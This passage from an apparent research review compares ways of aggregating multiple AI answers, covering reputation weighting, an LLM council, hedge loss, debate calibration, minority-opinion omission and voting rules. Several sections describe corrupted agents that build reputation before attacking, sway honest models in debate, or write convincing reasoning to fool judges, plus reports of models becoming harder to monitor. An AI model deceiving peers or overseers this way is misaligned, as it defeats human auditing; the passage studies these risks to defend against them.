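MiniRep had a clear advantage only in mathematics, where it beat every baseline in 84 of the 112 combinations. It was already 7.5 points ahead without an attack, and the attacks lowered both its best score and the baselines' best score by about five points. Its lead therefore seems to come mostly from choosing better among honest answers. In programming, against agents that first built up a reputation and then attacked, it beat the best baseline in five of eight comparisons, tied in two and lost one, by margins of one to three tasks in 100.

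Zhang and colleagues present MiniRep as a system for multi-agent debate, but their main tests reused stored answers and had no rounds of discussion. These tests measure how well MiniRep weights answers that the agents wrote independently. In a real debate, a malicious agent could persuade honest agents to repeat its claim, and MiniRep would then count their agreement as evidence that the claim is true.

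## Studies of whether the final answer is faithful to the samples

Accuracy scores don't show whether a final answer keeps the doubts, disagreements and sources found in the samples. Few researchers have measured this for multiple AI outputs, so some of the closest evidence comes from studies of models that rewrote a single text or summarized people's opinions.

### A council that keeps its notes

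*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, measures faithfulness most directly. In their council, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer a research question independently, without search tools. Grok 4.6, acting as an analyst, then reads the three answers, labeled A, B and C, and writes notes on what each one claims, where they agree or conflict, which sources they name and what the final answer should contain. A second call to Grok writes that answer from the question and the notes alone.

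The system saves the notes, so a reviewer who finds something missing from the answer can check whether the analyst or the writer left it out. The notes are the only link between the answer and its inputs. The writer's instructions forbid any mention of the candidates, and the writer can add things from its own knowledge. The notes are also long, averaging 7,150 words compared with 4,746 for the answers.

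A DeepSeek model scored the answers to 100 questions against checklists of 16 to 77 items. In direct fusion, Grok read the three candidate answers and wrote the final answer in one call.

| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 |
| Direct fusion | 69.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 |
| Council | 70.98 |
| Best candidate for each question, chosen with hindsight | 72.35 |

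The council clearly beat two of its members but only matched Claude, with 49 wins, 49 losses and two ties. An overseer who knew that Claude was the strongest member could have returned its answer unchanged and done about as well. The notes didn't clearly improve the answers either. On the 68 questions where both methods ran under the same Grok version label, direct fusion scored 1.69 points higher than the council.

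Wu and colleagues also counted how many desirable checklist items survived, grouped by how many candidates had met them. The last column shows the calculated result if an overseer returned one of the three candidates at random.

| Candidates that met the item | Items | Council | Direct fusion | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% | 66.7% |
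| 1 | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0% |

The council kept 88% of the items that at least one candidate had met, compared with 82% for a random candidate. But it lost about half of the items that only one candidate had met. The judge's decisions on some of those items may have been borderline, which would exaggerate the loss.

The bottom row shows that the council rarely supplied a desirable item that all three candidates had missed. It doesn't show how often the council added false statements of its own, because those wouldn't count as desirable items.

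In one case, the final answer kept the analyst's doubt about a sample. For a question about New Zealand's steel market, GPT had given employment figures by year. The analyst wrote in the notes that these should be presented as a rough range, and the final answer called them "a triangulation range, not a verbatim Stats NZ extract". In another case, caution lowered the answer's score. The analyst had ruled out naming a best insurer for investigative journalists without comparing the policies' wording, so the answer gave conditional advice. The judge gave it 1 out of 4 for ranking the providers, while GPT and Gemini each got 3.

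### Questions that a model should decline

Merging can also remove a refusal to answer. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) drew five samples from each of several models on 250 questions that rest on a false assumption, where the right response is to decline. They compared several ways of combining the samples. The table shows how often each method answered anyway.

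| Method | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 25% | 62% |
| Medoid | 22% | 62% |
| Consensus written by a model | 33% | 70% |
| Threshold synthesis | 11% | 27% |

A model that wrote a consensus from the five samples answered more of these questions than the samples did, possibly because a confident false answer has more content to merge than a refusal. But when the questions asked for references to support a false claim, the consensus included an answer less often than the average Qwen sample (33% against 76%) and about as often as the average Llama sample.

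In threshold synthesis, a program aligns the five samples word by word, and a model groups the differing passages by meaning. The program keeps only text found in at least half the samples. A model then repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if the remaining text is too fragmented. The method can therefore abstain even when every sample gave an answer. In a separate test on biographies, with a lower threshold, it tended to abstain when the samples were inaccurate. On average, 68% of the facts in Qwen's samples were correct, compared with only 31% in the samples that led the method to abstain.

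Ghosh and colleagues checked facts against reference texts, which measures truth rather than faithfulness to the candidates. The Fusion-of-N study used character matching, which traces wording but not meaning. No published study appears to have measured what share of a merged answer's statements had no support in any candidate.

### Lost hedges

A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that weakens a claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models repeatedly paraphrase medical reports, which contained 4.84 hedges per 100 words, and scientific texts, which contained 1.54. The hedges in the medical reports gradually weakened over successive paraphrases, while automatic scores for similarity of meaning stayed high. An overseer who used such a score to compare a final answer with its sources could easily miss this change. This is a particular concern for systems like Mixture-of-Agents, which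 rewrite text over several rounds.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing the transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal hedges changed less.

Both studies tested rewrites of one source at a time. Nobody appears to have compared the hedges in a pool of candidates with those in the answer merged from them. Selecting a single candidate preserves all its hedges, but a judge that favors confident writing may choose the candidate with the fewest.

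### Confidence after a vote or a debate

Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Aggregation can make stated confidence misleading even when it doesn't change the answer. In *Refine and Align* (2025), agents debate questions about images and then vote, and the system reports the average confidence of the agents on the winning side. If five agents are each 90% confident, it reports 90% whether they all agree or split three to two. Reporting the vote share as well would show the split, although vote share isn't a calibrated probability either, because models make some of the same mistakes.

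Debate can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between copies of a model with having the model revise its answers alone, and measured the gap between the model's average confidence when right and when wrong. For Qwen on hard general knowledge questions, the gap was 4.2 points after working alone and 1.4 after debate. For Llama on hard arithmetic, it was 9.3 points after working alone and 7.4 after debate. Confidence was also far too high in every setting. In the worst case, copies of Ministral reported 98.1% average confidence after debating arithmetic problems but were right 14.4% of the time.

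Choosing the most confident agent is therefore an unreliable way to settle a disagreement. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) likewise found that when two models disagreed, the one that was right often didn't have the higher raw confidence. These studies cover votes and debates. No study seems to compare how well calibrated selected and synthesized answers are when both come from the same pool.

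### Minority views in summaries

The best evidence on omitted dissent comes from summaries of people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions in its summaries.

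A pool of five AI outputs is much smaller, so a synthesizer has less reason to leave anything out. But the council's 51.1% for items from a single candidate suggests that omission remains a problem even with three outputs.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Ask a model to work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that this can improve coverage of minority opinions with larger models but is less reliable with smaller ones.
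- Write several summaries and select the best. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that this gave the best coverage and faithfulness of the methods it tested. The result then depends on the judge, as in any best-of-N rule.
- Refuse to publish an unsupported consensus. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes a gate that releases the synthesis of a debate only if its sources can be verified. Otherwise it issues a report of the conflicting positions and the missing evidence.

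An overseer could also test a synthesizer directly. One measure in *SelfReflect* (2025) has a judge model rate, from 0 to 10, how well a summary covers every answer in a set of samples and identifies which are common and which are rare. A correct answer that omits a three-to-two split among the samples would score poorly.

### When the minority is right

A correct minority answer can be lost during discussion, before the aggregator reads anything. In one of the attacks by Stan and Napoletano, the right answer to a psychology question was "relative deprivation". The only honest model proposed it at first, but switched after two corrupted models proposed a different answer and challenged the honest model's. The vote and the synthesizer then both returned the wrong answer. Even a faithful summary of the last round would have reported a consensus, so an overseer needs to keep the answers from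 before the discussion.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that gave in to a majority in this way. While an agent stated the majority's answer, its internal activity still represented the fact on which its original answer depended. The researchers caution that this doesn't show what the agent believed. The other "agents" in the test were also scripts that repeated one sentence. Still, the text of a discussion can show less disagreement than the models' internal activity does.

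If the dissenting answer reaches the aggregator, the aggregator still has to recognize when it is right without overturning too many correct majorities, as in the debates where a classifier could overrule the vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* reports results separately for cases where the majority is right and cases where it is wrong, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (AMC). A plain vote would score 100% in the columns where the majority is right and 0% in the others.

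| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| Model checks the points where the reasoning diverges | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Whether such a method beats a vote depends on how often the minority is right. On GSM8K, checking the points of divergence loses 2.7% of the correct majorities and rescues 65.4% of the correct minorities, so it beats a vote if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The judge loses 10.4% and rescues 6.7%, so it would help only if correct minorities were more common than correct majorities.

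### Inverse Surprising Popularity

A contributor's record of agreement with the others can also help a correct minority, without an answer key. Ai and colleagues propose a method called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which uses predictions of how each contributor will answer given what another one said. A program estimates these predictions by counting how often each pair of models gave the same answers on many earlier questions, rather than by asking the models.

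The rule compares the votes for an answer with the votes one would expect if each contributor had said something else. With $N$ contributors and $K$ options, the advantage of answer $s$ is

$$\text{adv}(s) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[a_i = s] \;-\; \sum_{i}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\neq a_j} P(A_i = s \mid A_j = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer that contributor $i$ gave and $A_i$ stands for its answer to a typical question. The rule returns the answer with the largest advantage.

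In an example from the paper, contributors 1 and 2 are always right, and contributors 3 and 4 guess between two options. Over many questions, 1 and 2 always agree, and every other pair agrees half the time. On a new question, 1 and 2 answer A while 3 and 4 answer B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 2 | 2 |
| Expected votes | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Advantage | +0.33 | −0.33 |

The expected votes for A come from reversing everyone's answer. If contributor 2 had said B, contributor 1 would certainly not have said A, so that prediction is 0. Contributors 3 and 4 reveal nothing about contributor 1, so their predictions are 0.5 each. The average for contributor 1 is 0.33, as it is for contributor 2. Contributors 3 and 4 add 0.5 each, for a total of 1.67. A wins because it has more votes than expected.

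The older "surprisingly popular" rule uses the contributors' actual answers instead of reversing them, and here it would return B. It was designed for human crowds, which tend to underestimate how many people will give the right answer. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have much less of this bias. They prove that the correct answer's average advantage is smallest under the older rule, and at least as large under their own rule as under a majority vote.

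The example breaks a tie but doesn't overturn a majority. Suppose a fifth contributor also guesses, and all three guessers say B. The expected votes are then 2.25 for A and 2.75 for B, so B wins with its three votes. A two-step version does better. It treats the first rule's answers as if they were correct, estimates each contributor's accuracy $x_i$ from how often it matches them, and gives its vote the weight

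$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

Contributors 1 and 2 match the first rule's answers 87.5% of the time, and the guessers match those answers 62.5% of the time, which gives weights of about 1.95 and 0.51. A now beats B by 3.89 to 1.53, even though it has only two of the five votes.

The experiments show a similar difference between the two versions. The table gives accuracy for a pool of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

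| Test | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Two-step version | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal health program (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option | 17.2% | 18.7% | 24.8% | not reported |

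The last row is closest to the case of a truthful minority. The two-step version gained 7.6 points there but still got three quarters of the questions wrong.

The method assumes that every contributor does at least as well as guessing. If contributors 1 and 2 were corrupted and always agreed on a wrong answer, their record of agreement would look the same, and both versions would favor their answers. Peer prediction in Truthful Text Summarization has a similar weakness.

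### Whether a selected answer is easier to audit

A selected answer comes with its contributor's reasoning and action log, so an auditor can follow how that contributor produced it. With a merged answer, the auditor first has to find out which contributor each sentence came from. *Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) lists this kind of attribution as an open problem, including whom to credit when several models give slightly different answers.

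This advantage is real when the record contains something the auditor can check, such as a calculation, a test result or a list of opened files, but it is smaller when the record is only written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 questions about the process behind a model's reasoning text. On half the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions.

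The written reasoning may also be missing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which, without written working, solved problems that take strong mathematics students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that take them at most six minutes.

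A corrupted contributor also writes its own reasoning, and a judge may have selected its answer because that reasoning was convincing. Auditors should therefore give more weight to logs that the contributor couldn't edit. They also need access to the rejected candidates so they can see any disagreement.

Someone auditing a synthesized answer can use saved notes like the council's as a partial substitute for a single contributor's record. But a model wrote those notes too, and Wu and colleagues traced claims through them in only two cases.
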